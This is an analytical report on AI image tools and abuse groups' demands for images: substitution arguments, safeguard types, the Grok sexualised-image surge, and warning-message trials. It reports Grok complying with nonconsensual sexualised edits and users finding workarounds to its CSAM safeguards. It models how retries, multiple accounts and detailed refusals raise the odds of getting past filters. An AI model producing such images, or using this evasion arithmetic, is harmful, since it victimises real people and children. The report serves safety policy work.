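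Even on its own terms, the argument needs existing contributors to change what they do. Suppose AI makes contributing easier, so that the number of contributors is multiplied by *g*, and that a share *s* of them now send synthetic content instead of recordings. If each person sends as much as before, the number of recordings falls only when

g(1 − s) < 1, which means s > 1 − 1/g.

For recordings to become rarer when there are 50% more contributors, more than a third of all contributors must send synthetic content instead. With twice as many contributors, more than half must. The people AI brings in probably have no recordings, so a high share is quite possible. But if they are the only ones who use AI, the number of recordings stays the same and the synthetic content is added to them. The number falls only if people who used to send recordings switch to synthetic content.

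Whether a group would switch to synthetic images depends on what it wants. A group that wants more pictures might be satisfied with them, but a 764 offshoot that wants proof of control over a victim wouldn't be if it knew they were synthetic.

The calculation also counts synthetic content as harmless, which is wrong in many cases. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) sets out seven kinds of harm, beginning with the use of AI to depict real children. Some of these children are known victims of earlier abuse, and others are children around the offender who had not been abused before. The substitution argument barely applies in the Korean rooms. A sexual fake of a classmate harms her because it depicts her, and in most cases there was no recording for the fake to replace.

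AI can also make recordings of abuse more valuable to offenders, who use them to train custom models as well as to view. Abuse images can also end up in the training data of general-purpose models. Ó Ciardha and colleagues recount that a researcher found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5 billion captioned images. The dataset's publisher later dealt with the problem, but developers had already trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, on data that included some illegal material.

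The reply about normalisation is plausible but harder to establish. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest two ways synthetic content could lead people to offend. Users of legal pornography might move on to it in search of more extreme material, and people with a sexual interest in children who had avoided CSAM might try it because it seems safe or legal. A community that praises such material could encourage both. The Internet Watch Foundation supports this concern with a 2021 survey of 5,171 people, in which 44% said viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children and 37% said they had sought it.

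Those figures are alarming, but they concern CSAM in general and rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them. They don't show what the same people would have done without the material, or whether synthetic content has a weaker or stronger effect than recordings. The evidence against substitution is therefore stronger about harm to the people in the pictures than about viewers' behaviour.

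Synthetic content also makes it harder to find children who need help. Investigators have to work out whether a picture shows a real child, and the time they spend on synthetic images delays the search for real victims. Mistaking real abuse for a fake is worse, because police may then leave a child with the abuser. Defendants can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that genuine evidence is synthetic. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, such claims have had limited use in CSAM cases so far, though courts already face disputes over synthetic media. A group whose members switched entirely to synthetic images might record less abuse, but its images would still take up investigators' time.

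## How much harder do refusals and rate limits make it to produce a contribution?

Someone who needs AI-made images to get into a group will find them much harder to get from some services than from others. In January 2026, Reuters reporters asked several chatbots for sexualised edits of photos, often adding that the person in the photo hadn't agreed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every time. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, usually complied.

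Refusals and rate limits are a serious obstacle when a group requires hundreds of images, but a much smaller one when it requires a single image.

### What each check can judge

Developers start working on refusals before a model exists. OpenAI removes the CSAM it finds from its training data so that its models don't learn to produce it, and also trains them to decline harmful requests. Removing illegal images isn't enough by itself, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to combine the two. A model trained to decline harmful requests has only the information in the conversation, so it can't check a user's claim that the woman in a photo agreed to an edit.

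A request classifier catches blunt requests with little compute, but it has to predict what the picture will show. An output classifier checks the finished picture, so it can catch a sexual image that came from an innocent-sounding request.

Providers can also check uploads by hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of a file and looks for it in a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. OpenAI tells developers that this works even after someone resizes or compresses the file. But a newly generated picture isn't on any list, so hash matching mostly catches people who upload known material. Finding new material takes a classifier built for that purpose. An app that relied only on OpenAI's general moderation tool would have no specific check for CSAM in pictures, because the tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

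| Check | What it examines | What it can judge | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to decline | The conversation | Whether a request resembles ones the model learned to decline | Whether the user is telling the truth |
| Request classifier | Text and uploads | Explicit wording | What the finished picture will show |
| Hash matching | Uploaded files | Whether a file matches known abuse material | Anything new |
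| Output classifier | The finished picture | Nudity, pose and apparent age | Whether a real person agreed to it |

CSAM is the simpler case for these checks because no purpose makes it acceptable, so the provider doesn't need to know whether the user wants the picture for himself or for a group. It can be hard to tell whether a picture shows a 16-year-old or a 20-year-old, but the evidence is in the request or the picture.

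### Edits that look ordinary

Online shops routinely use image tools to edit the clothes in photos. The same edit can be abusive if the photo shows a real woman who never agreed to it, so the provider has to judge facts that may not appear in the request.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on X in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them, Grok produced a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request. About three-quarters of these conversations combined two or more kinds of change, and many of the changes would look harmless on their own. A filter that judges each request separately, or looks only for nudity and explicit words, will miss some of these requests. Fontana and colleagues therefore want platforms to check the whole conversation, including the original photo, before publishing an image.

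Even people who can read the whole conversation don't always agree on how to label it. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, and their agreement was about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They differed, for example, over whether the picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which no nudity filter would catch.

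Some abusive images are getting harder to recognise. *Subtlefakes* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a type that Maiberg had been seeing on X for several months. Someone takes a real photograph of a famous actor, say on a red carpet, and makes her dress slightly more revealing or changes her pose. Maiberg, who reports on AI images, doubted that he would spot these while scrolling. The accounts that post them mostly seem to want views, which X pays for, and the article doesn't connect them with a contribution requirement.

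Such edits might satisfy some abuse groups but not others. A group that wants explicit fakes would probably reject a slightly altered photo, and filters recognise explicit fakes best. But a group that wants to humiliate a particular woman might prefer a picture that her friends would believe, which would also be the hardest kind for a provider to refuse.

### Trying again

No filter catches everything, and a user can send a request more than once. Let p be the probability that a forbidden request gets through. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

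1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a user who tries 100 times would more likely than not get an image from a service that blocks 99% of forbidden requests. The table shows how quickly the chance changes with p. Its last column gives the average number of tries needed to collect 300 images, the number demanded in the Korean room. All values of p are illustrative.

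| Chance that one request gets through | At least one image in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | Average tries for 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |

Refusals are much better at preventing a large batch than a single image. If 1% of requests succeed, a determined person could get one image in an afternoon, but 300 images would take about 30,000 requests.

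Real tries are rarely independent, so assuming that they are can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. A classifier may treat the same request the same way every time. A 1% success rate could mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, in which case sending a single request 100 times would leave the chance at 1%. OpenAI's figure for sexual prompts that ended in forbidden pictures, 0.52%, is an average over many different prompts, so it doesn't show how much a user would gain by repeating one of them.

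People also learn from refusals and share what works, so later attempts succeed more often than the first. *Grok’d*, by the British research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), says that on 9 January 2026 CIR analysts took 15 minutes to find two ways users were getting around Grok's safeguards against CSAM. The analysts reported both to X. Once one member of a group knows a workaround like these, every member can have a high chance of succeeding on the first try.

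The provider can also respond by closing the gap in its safeguards or banning the account after repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends that AI systems watch for people who keep rewording a forbidden request to get it past the safeguards. If a ban usually comes after five blocked requests, the 63% figure does not apply to anyone with a single account.

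### Spreading the work over days and accounts

Rate limits are easier to analyse, because a cap doesn't depend on what a picture shows. If a group demands Q images, the cap is L images per account per day and the newcomer has k accounts, the work takes at least

Q ÷ (L × k) days.

If each account were capped at 10 images a day, a quota of 300 would take one account 30 days and ten accounts three days, while a demand for one image would be unaffected. These illustrative figures assume that every request succeeds. A cap would matter most to a newcomer with one account and a short deadline. It would matter less under a rule like Dreamboard's, which gave members 50 days, enough for one account to make 500 images.

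Caps and refusals work much better together, as long as the cap counts blocked requests. At a 1% success rate, a newcomer would need 30,000 requests to get 300 images, which would take one account more than eight years at 10 requests a day. If the cap counts only finished images, the newcomer can keep retrying as fast as the service allows. This seems a strong reason to count blocked requests, though doing so would be hard on users whose harmless requests the filters keep blocking by mistake.

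A cap of 10 images a day would also annoy many ordinary customers, such as someone illustrating a children's book. OpenAI's policy proposals suggest slowing down users whose behaviour indicates exploitative intent. The provider could then leave the general cap high and apply a low one only after suspicious requests. But a user can escape the low cap by opening a new account, so it does little where accounts are free and instant.

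Rate limits do even less when many people each want only a few images. Grok's image features on X were at first free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). If those limits still applied at the start of January, they didn't prevent one of the largest bursts of image-based abuse on record.

### What happened when X restricted Grok

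The Grok case, in which people's access to a tool changed without researchers arranging it, is the best natural experiment on this question. In late December 2025, users on X began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photos. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

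Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised vary with the definition. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked some by hand, and concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65% from a random sample of 20,000 images, but it also counted men and children. Independent researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, reasonably close to the average of 200,000 implied by the 41% estimate.

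On 9 January, X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images but give no figure for afterwards. AI Forensics reports that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them after it. If these users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody had subscribed to regain access, the total would have fallen by 78%.

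The kind of images changed too. AI Forensics found that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Combined with the 78% fall in the number of images, this means that images of people in minimal attire fell by roughly 95% or more. For every 100 images before the restriction, 53 were of that kind. Afterwards there would have been 22 images, with at most two or three of that kind.

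The cause of the fall is less clear. X announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in photos (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The share had already dropped by then, so X may have switched on new filters before announcing them. Paying users may also have wanted different pictures from other users, and the craze may have been fading under public criticism. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, just before the second measurement. The payment rule and the filters probably both helped, but nobody can separate their effects with these figures.

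Fontana and colleagues studied conversations from 19 February to 27 March, after all of these changes, and about 3% of those with an image still involved a sexualised picture of a real person. This figure isn't comparable with AI Forensics' 53%, because AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal attire, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person. They have no comparable figure from before the restrictions.

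The 1,526 remaining cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users were responsible for about a fifth of them. These nine averaged only about 34 cases each over 37 days, so a rate limit of 10 images a day might rarely have stopped them, even allowing for conversations that the researchers' sample missed.

The restrictions also applied only to Grok's account on X. In January, CIR found that anyone could use the image tool on Grok's own website without logging in or giving a bank card. AI Forensics reports that the images people made there were far more explicit than those on X. Social Media Today reports that, months later, WIRED checked hundreds of public links on Grok's site and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent.

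This gap matters more for contribution requirements than for the craze on X. Many users there wanted a public audience, and the craze lost much of its appeal once Grok's account stopped replying with pictures. A newcomer to an abuse group only needs a file to send, so a private tool suits him just as well or better. The 95% estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much harder the restrictions made it to produce a contribution, and they may have made it no harder for anyone willing to open Grok's website.

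Requiring payment could still have had some effect by making users easier to identify. CIR argues that banned users find it harder to return when each new account needs billing information. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder doubted this, telling Fortune (2026) that it is easy "to provide false info and use temporary payment methods". Both points seem right for different people, since paying with a traceable card probably deters a teenager acting on impulse more than someone who already hides his identity.

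### How often do services refuse?

The Reuters test is one of the few tests that put the same kind of request to several services. In two rounds, on 14–16 January and 27–28 January, nine reporters submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

In the first round, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade them. In the second round, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, chance could explain the lower rate, and Reuters couldn't determine whether the model had changed.

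Grok failed to comply 24 times, but it returned a message describing the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it didn't answer, gave an error or showed a different person. Some of the apparent refusals may have been malfunctions, which a user could get past by trying again.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama's perfect record of refusals is impressive, but it doesn't show that they would withstand a persistent user. If Reuters sent all 98 prompts to each service, each could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, by the usual statistical rule for tests with no failures. At that rate, a user who made 100 independent tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The test is still large enough to show that Grok was far more permissive than the other three.

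The reporters also made refusing easier by often stating outright that the subject hadn't consented. A real abuser has no reason to say this, and the rivals might have declined less often without that warning. But the reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which filters generally catch more easily than revealing clothes. The test therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to get the explicit fakes that several of the Korean rooms wanted.

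### Why CSAM safeguards are hard to test

Nobody in the United States can lawfully run the Reuters test for CSAM, because making the material is a crime even for testers. OpenAI says the ban also covers tests with simulated CSAM.

British companies had the same problem. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (November 2025), the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that they were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or nonconsensual intimate imagery, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. He added that developers therefore couldn't identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked. Without testing, a developer can't tell whether p in the retry formula is 0.1% or 1%, yet the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 10% in the first case and 63% in the second.

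Britain has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. It allows the government to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, and the amendments that Hanson described cover all three kinds of material. The Act alone doesn't allow any company to begin testing, because testers need both the regulations and an authorisation. The law firm DWF has told police forces that the Act isn't fully in force and that some of it depends on further regulations.

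The Act also creates an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator optimised to make CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, says the offence is aimed at offenders who modify models and doesn't criminalise AI developers. But a researcher studying one of these modified models would now need the testing defence even to keep a copy.

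US states have been faster to ban AI-made CSAM than to protect those who test AI safeguards against it. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, and more than half of those laws dated from 2024 or 2025, according to OpenAI's April 2026 policy proposals. OpenAI also asks states to protect companies that test their safeguards in good faith, and asks federal policymakers for clear protections for tests that involve images.

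OpenAI also wants state laws to make clear that a deliberate attempt to generate CSAM is a crime even when the safeguards block it. Under such a law, a newcomer whose request was refused would have no image to give the group, but he would already have committed an offence, and the provider would have a record of it. If he believed that the provider reports such requests, the legal risk might deter him more than the wasted effort.

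### When refusals hit the wrong people

Stricter filters also block people with good reasons to discuss abuse, a problem known as over-refusal. A woman who wants help writing a takedown request has to describe the fake image of her. Moderators need to sort reported posts, and researchers need to classify abusive conversations. These requests contain many of the same words as an offender's, and sometimes the same pictures.

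Published measurements of how often blocking abuse also blocks acceptable requests are hard to find, but findings from Fontana and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They used an AI model to search the 50,041 Grok conversations for abuse. It flagged 2,643, of which a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, so 1,117 (42% of those flagged) were false alarms. If X had used this detector to block images automatically, it would have stopped most of the abuse but also about one in every 43 acceptable conversations. The researchers had set the model up to miss as little abuse as possible because a person would check the results. A less sensitive setting would block fewer acceptable conversations but let more abuse through.

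In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the photo, and the conversation gave no way to verify this. If they were telling the truth, the edits may not have been wrong, and refusing would have denied adults an edit of their own picture. But a service that accepted such claims without checking would invite false ones.

CIR is more optimistic about how much abuse platforms can block. Its analysts looked at about 1,600 abusive image requests that users sent to Grok during one hour on 7 January, and more than half contained similar or repeated language that served only to undress or degrade people. Blocking those phrases would hardly affect other users. However, CIR found the requests partly by searching for keywords, which probably made abusive requests look more repetitive than they were. When requests don't contain such language, filters are also most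 likely to miss abuse or block harmless requests.

Over-refusal can increase the harm to people who fight abuse. Fontana and colleagues had one person review all 2,643 flagged conversations, to limit how many of them saw disturbing material. If AI tools refuse to help with such work, people have to look at more of the material themselves. The researchers avoided that problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider could refuse their requests. A survivor with a phone and a commercial chatbot usually doesn't have that option, and she may be less likely than an offender to keep trying after a refusal.

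## Can the wording of a refusal change what the user does next?

After a refusal, a user can reword the request, go to another service or give up. The provider can't make that choice, but it can easily change what the user reads at that moment. Researchers have tested similar messages on people looking for sexual images online. Warnings deterred some of them, and better wording led more of them to click for help. But these studies looked at individual searchers, and someone whose group is waiting for a contribution may react differently.

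### One message for several kinds of reader

A plain statement that the image is illegal could be enough to deter a curious newcomer, who may never have thought about the law. A committed newcomer has probably already accepted the legal risk. But some committed offenders want to stop, and they might respond to an offer of confidential help.

A child acting under a group's orders keeps going because they fear the group. A legal warning could make this worse by adding a fear of the police. It would be more useful to tell the child where people who are being threatened can get help. A refusal can include that information even if the child never mentions a threat.

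The provider usually can't tell these people apart, so the same refusal has to suit all of them. Google had a similar problem with the warning it shows above the results when somebody searches for CSAM. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older version mostly told people how to report material. A 2025 redesign put help for people worried about their own behaviour first, followed by victim support and then reporting.

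It is awkward for a company to refer users to a confidential helpline when it also reports them, as OpenAI does after any attempt to request CSAM. The helpline may keep a call confidential, but the company will still report the request. A refusal that promises confidentiality without mentioning the report would mislead people, but mentioning it may scare them away from the helpline.

### Trials on decoy websites

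The best evidence that a warning can stop someone comes from randomised trials in Australia led by Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law. His team set up a realistic men's fitness website with adverts for pornography sites that didn't exist. Some people who clicked an advert went straight to the fake site's front page, while others first saw a warning. The researchers then counted how many clicked "enter".

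*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) describes the first trial, in which an advert offered "barely legal" pornography as a legal stand-in for CSAM. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a later trial that used the same bait to compare warnings about consequences with offers of therapeutic help. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial most relevant to contribution requirements, which was run between the other two with Australia's online safety regulator. Its advert promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

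| Bait | People | Went on without a warning | Went on after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, first trial | 419 | 73% | 50% when the warning mentioned police monitoring or criminal law |
| Free pornography in return for an upload | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with text and an animation |
| "Barely legal" pornography, later trial | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

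In the upload trial, the warning read, "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18," and gave the regulator's web address. The animation showed a man uploading an image and then being arrested. The difference between the two versions was small and could have been due to chance.

These are large effects for one short message, and random assignment makes it likely that the warning screen caused them. But nobody uploaded anything, because clicking "enter" only brought up a maintenance notice. Some of the men may have been curious about the site without having a picture to give. The warned group also had an extra screen to click through, so some of the effect may have come from the interruption rather than the wording.

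The warning seems to have mainly deterred hesitant people. Among those who reached the front page, 64% of the unwarned group clicked "enter", compared with 78% of those who had continued past the text warning and 80% of those who had continued past the animation. If all of a group's applicants saw such a warning, the group might therefore get fewer but more determined newcomers.

The participants were probably men aged 18 to 32, whereas most suspects in Korean deepfake cases are teenagers. Prichard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adolescents rated a warning that police might be called as less effective than adults did, perhaps because the adolescents didn't believe it. Prichard and colleagues expect teenagers to take a plain statement of the law more seriously, but they couldn't recruit minors to test this.

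### The Pornhub chatbot

From February 2021, people in Britain who searched Pornhub for terms linked to CSAM saw a warning that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. In March 2022 the Internet Watch Foundation added a chatbot called reThink, which gave prewritten answers and offered the same help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the project until August 2023.

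The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. Users asked it for more information 1,656 times and clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times, about once per 5,700 appearances. Helpline staff identified 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that the project had probably prompted. These people may have benefited a great deal, but they were a tiny fraction of those who saw the offer.

In the project, almost 82% of the 2.18 million sessions with a warning had only one, but we can't tell from this how many people the warning stopped. The figure counts sessions rather than people, so someone who came back on another device would count again. There were also no figures from before the warning existed, so we don't know how many people would have searched only once anyway. Some people may have realised that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and looked elsewhere.

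Comparing different months gives a rough idea of what the chatbot added. In July 2021, before the chatbot was introduced, 0.101% of searches triggered the warning. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when it was off for most of the month. These figures are consistent with the chatbot having a modest deterrent effect, but the operators also changed the warning's text in May and June 2023, and other things may have changed over the two years.

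Some of the people who contacted the helpline wanted to change their behaviour, others were terrified of going to prison, and others only wanted staff to remove the warning so that they could carry on. Some of this last group got angry when staff couldn't. The chatbot handled about half of the typed conversations in the sample badly. Interest in it fell over time, most sharply after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

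### Does the choice of words matter?

The Google study compared a redesigned warning with the earlier version, rather than with no warning. Umbach and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, used the company's logs to follow nearly 700,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the redesigned warning. They compared the change there with the trend in five countries without it. The share of sessions with a repeat search for CSAM fell by 3.8 percentage points more than expected from that trend.

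People clicked on an offer of help in 0.73% of the sessions. In Britain, where the old warning already had a help button, the share was 0.5% in the month before the change and 1.7% in the month after. The layout changed along with the words, so the increase can't be attributed to the wording alone. The logs also don't show whether a person gave up or switched from Google to a dark web browser.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) separated wording from layout more cleanly, in an experiment on a dark web search engine. The engine blocks searches for CSAM and shows a warning instead of results, which is closer to an AI refusal than Google's box is. It rotated nine messages over 70 days in 2025 and assigned them at random on seven of those days. On the random days, people clicked for help about 12% of the time after seeing a neutral message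 that just described a self-help programme. All eight other messages had higher click rates. The highest, roughly 20%, was for a message stressing that searching for and viewing such images adds to the harm to children.

However, the share of searches that triggered a warning didn't detectably change. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures had already put off many of the people who could be deterred. The experiment shows that wording can lead more people to look at an offer of help, but not that it makes them search less. It also doesn't show what people did after clicking.

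People's own accounts are more encouraging. In a survey of over 6,000 people searching for CSAM, described in Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. But that figure counts reflection even without a change in behaviour, and people may overstate how much a warning affected them.

Threats of arrest are less believable on the dark web, where users know they are hard to trace. An AI provider with account and payment records can make a more believable threat, and a provider that reports attempts can tell users that it does. None of these experiments tested such warnings on an AI service.

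### How AI models word their refusals

AI companies already offer support in some refusals, but often for problems other than involvement in these groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the New Zealand company ThroughLine to direct users who seem at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder to crisis support, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). ThroughLine is considering expanding its service to cover violent extremism and has held talks with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online hate. Such a service might reach some people involved with groups like 764 if its designers plan for victims as well as people drawn to violence.

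A model can also include crisis helplines in its refusals without a separate service. ASIS International reported that Anthropic's Claude often did this when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots with requests that a would-be attacker might make.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the replies. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, and 23% gave no reason. When prompted for Telegram rooms that share CSAM, Claude Opus 4.6 refused and gave the number of the Stop It Now helpline for people "struggling with attraction to children".

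That offer makes sense for some users, but a teenager who wants to impress a group may not think it applies to him, and a child under threat would not either. Li and colleagues also warn that such wording can feel like an accusation and provoke users into arguing with the refusal. This concern is plausible but untested, because they analysed only what the models wrote and not how users reacted.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated different refusals while imagining that they had an innocent or a malicious motive. They liked bare refusals least, refusals that gave a reason more, and general information without usable details most. A provider can't offer part of an abusive image in the same way, but it can give a short reason. The study measured what people thought of a reply, not whether they tried again, and those who imagined a malicious motive had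 nothing at stake.

### What young people tell helplines

Young people who contact helplines often describe a gradual path into offending. In *Experiences of Young Offenders of Child Sexual Exploitation Material*, van der Bruggen, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2026) analysed staff notes on people aged 25 or under who had contacted the Dutch Stop It Now helpline. More than a third of those who had offended described moving on to more extreme pornography over time. They often began on legal sites, searching for "teens" in the hope of finding performers about their own age. Many were also anxious, depressed or under stress, and a small number had come across CSAM by accident, for example when someone sent it to them.

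Many of these callers had questions about what was legal. This supports including a clear legal explanation in a refusal, since some young users may not know the law. But people who call a helpline are already worried enough to ask for help, so they are probably easier to reach than those who don't. Their accounts of escalating use are also weak evidence about a teenager whom a group has told to produce an image by tonight.

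For that teenager, an offer of help with "your sexual thoughts" could seem irrelevant or even insulting. A better refusal might add one sentence: "If someone is pressuring or threatening you to make this, you can get help, even if you have already sent something." The last clause matters because a child who has already contributed may think it's too late to get help. This wording is only a suggestion and should be tested first with survivors and helpline staff.

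### Could a refusal make things worse?

In a group that admires people for beating a filter, members can treat a refusal as a challenge. The 4chan contest to get sexual images of famous women from commercial AI tools shows that some people respond this way. A stern lecture might make the contest more appealing by giving participants something to mock. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping refusals short, calm and much the same each time.

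The challenge matters less when a group rewards the image itself. A newcomer who has to supply 300 pictures gains nothing from choosing the most difficult tool. In the decoy trials, the warning also turned back far more men than it provoked, if it provoked any. But the men in the trials had no audience, and the trials didn't compare a lecture with a calmer message, so the results can't show how players in a contest would react to different wording.

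A detailed explanation could also do more harm than good by teaching the user what to change. In a made-up example, each try has a 1% chance of getting through, so a user who makes 20 independent tries has about an 18% chance of at least one success. If the explanation raises the chance per try to 3%, that overall chance rises to about 46%. Even if the explanation also persuaded the user to stop after ten tries, it would still be about 26%.

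The provider can avoid most of this risk by explaining which rule a request broke without revealing how the filter detected it. "This would be a sexual image of a real person who may not have agreed" gives a reason, while naming the word or detail that triggered the block shows the user what to edit. The drawback is that people whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake would benefit from knowing what went wrong. A way to appeal would help them without giving everyone else the same hint. The warning experiments don't show how large this risk is, because their messages were about the law, harm and help, not how the filter worked.

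### When a group is waiting

The results probably apply best to a curious person who has only just heard about a group's requirement. Like the men on the fitness website, he can leave without losing much. The effect would probably still be smaller than the 17 to 22 percentage points in the upload trial, because someone who has opened an AI tool to make a particular image has gone further than someone who clicked an advert.

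A committed newcomer has more to lose by stopping, because he may have passed an interview, made friends or given the operator his real name. Members can also tell him to expect the warning and ignore it. He sees the message for a few seconds, whereas members may talk to him every day. I expect wording to make little difference to most such newcomers, although a few may be looking for a reason to leave.

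We can infer almost nothing from these experiments about how coerced children would respond. The case for offering help is more that it could matter a lot to one child and is easy to include. Even a response rate as low as Google's 0.73% would be worthwhile. But someone has to answer when the child calls, and use of the Pornhub chatbot peaked at 10 p.m., when the Stop It Now helpline was closed.

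## What can a provider learn from accounts that it cannot learn from single requests?

A single request to an AI service rarely shows whether users want a picture for themselves or for a group. An account's history also shows how often they have tried and how many pictures they want. If the provider compares accounts, it may notice several strangers asking for the same thing in the same week. This is probably the best sign in the provider's own records that a group is demanding the pictures. But finding such patterns means searching the activity of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

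### Repeated attempts by one account

Anyone can set off a filter by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters mistakenly block 1% of ordinary requests and that ten million innocent users each make 100 requests. If the mistakes are random, about 34,000 of these users will have five or more requests blocked, but only about one will have ten or more. A newcomer who needs 300 images from a service that blocks 99% of forbidden requests would have more than ten requests blocked almost immediately. Counting blocked requests therefore seems a very good way to tell such newcomers from innocent users.

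In practice, though, mistaken blocks repeatedly affect the same people, such as moderators and survivors of abuse. So ten blocked requests are a good reason for a trained person to review the account, but not for software to close it.

An account's history also helps the police. In its April 2026 policy proposals, OpenAI recommends that providers include the sequence of attempts in their reports to NCMEC, along with device identifiers where the law allows, and that they combine everything about one user into one report instead of filing one per picture.

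One account's history mostly shows persistence. A member of a group with a quota like Dreamboard's could produce a burst of requests every seven weeks, but so could someone who makes pictures only for himself.

### How much does a ban achieve?

Providers differ in how quickly they ban users. OpenAI bans users after any attempt to make CSAM. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of its rule against sexually explicit content.

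Let *p* be the chance that a forbidden request succeeds and *b* the chance that a failed one leads to a ban. If the user keeps trying, the chance of getting a picture before the ban is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b).

With p = 1% and b = 20%, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.208, or about 4.8%. A user with ten accounts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.048)^10, or about 39%. The table keeps p at 1% and varies the other two numbers.

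| Chance that a failed try leads to a ban | Success with one account | With 10 accounts | With 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |

Bans don't make any single try less likely to work, so the user still needs about 100 tries on average to get one picture. At a 20% ban rate, those tries use up about 21 accounts. The effect of bans therefore depends heavily on how much time and money a new account takes. If an account is free and takes a minute to open, opening 21 takes about 20 minutes. If each account costs $10, the first picture costs about $208, and a batch of 300 would take about 5,940 accounts and $59,400.

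A provider can make accounts harder to open by asking for a payment card or proof of identity. That also burdens people who don't have a card and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including survivors of abuse.

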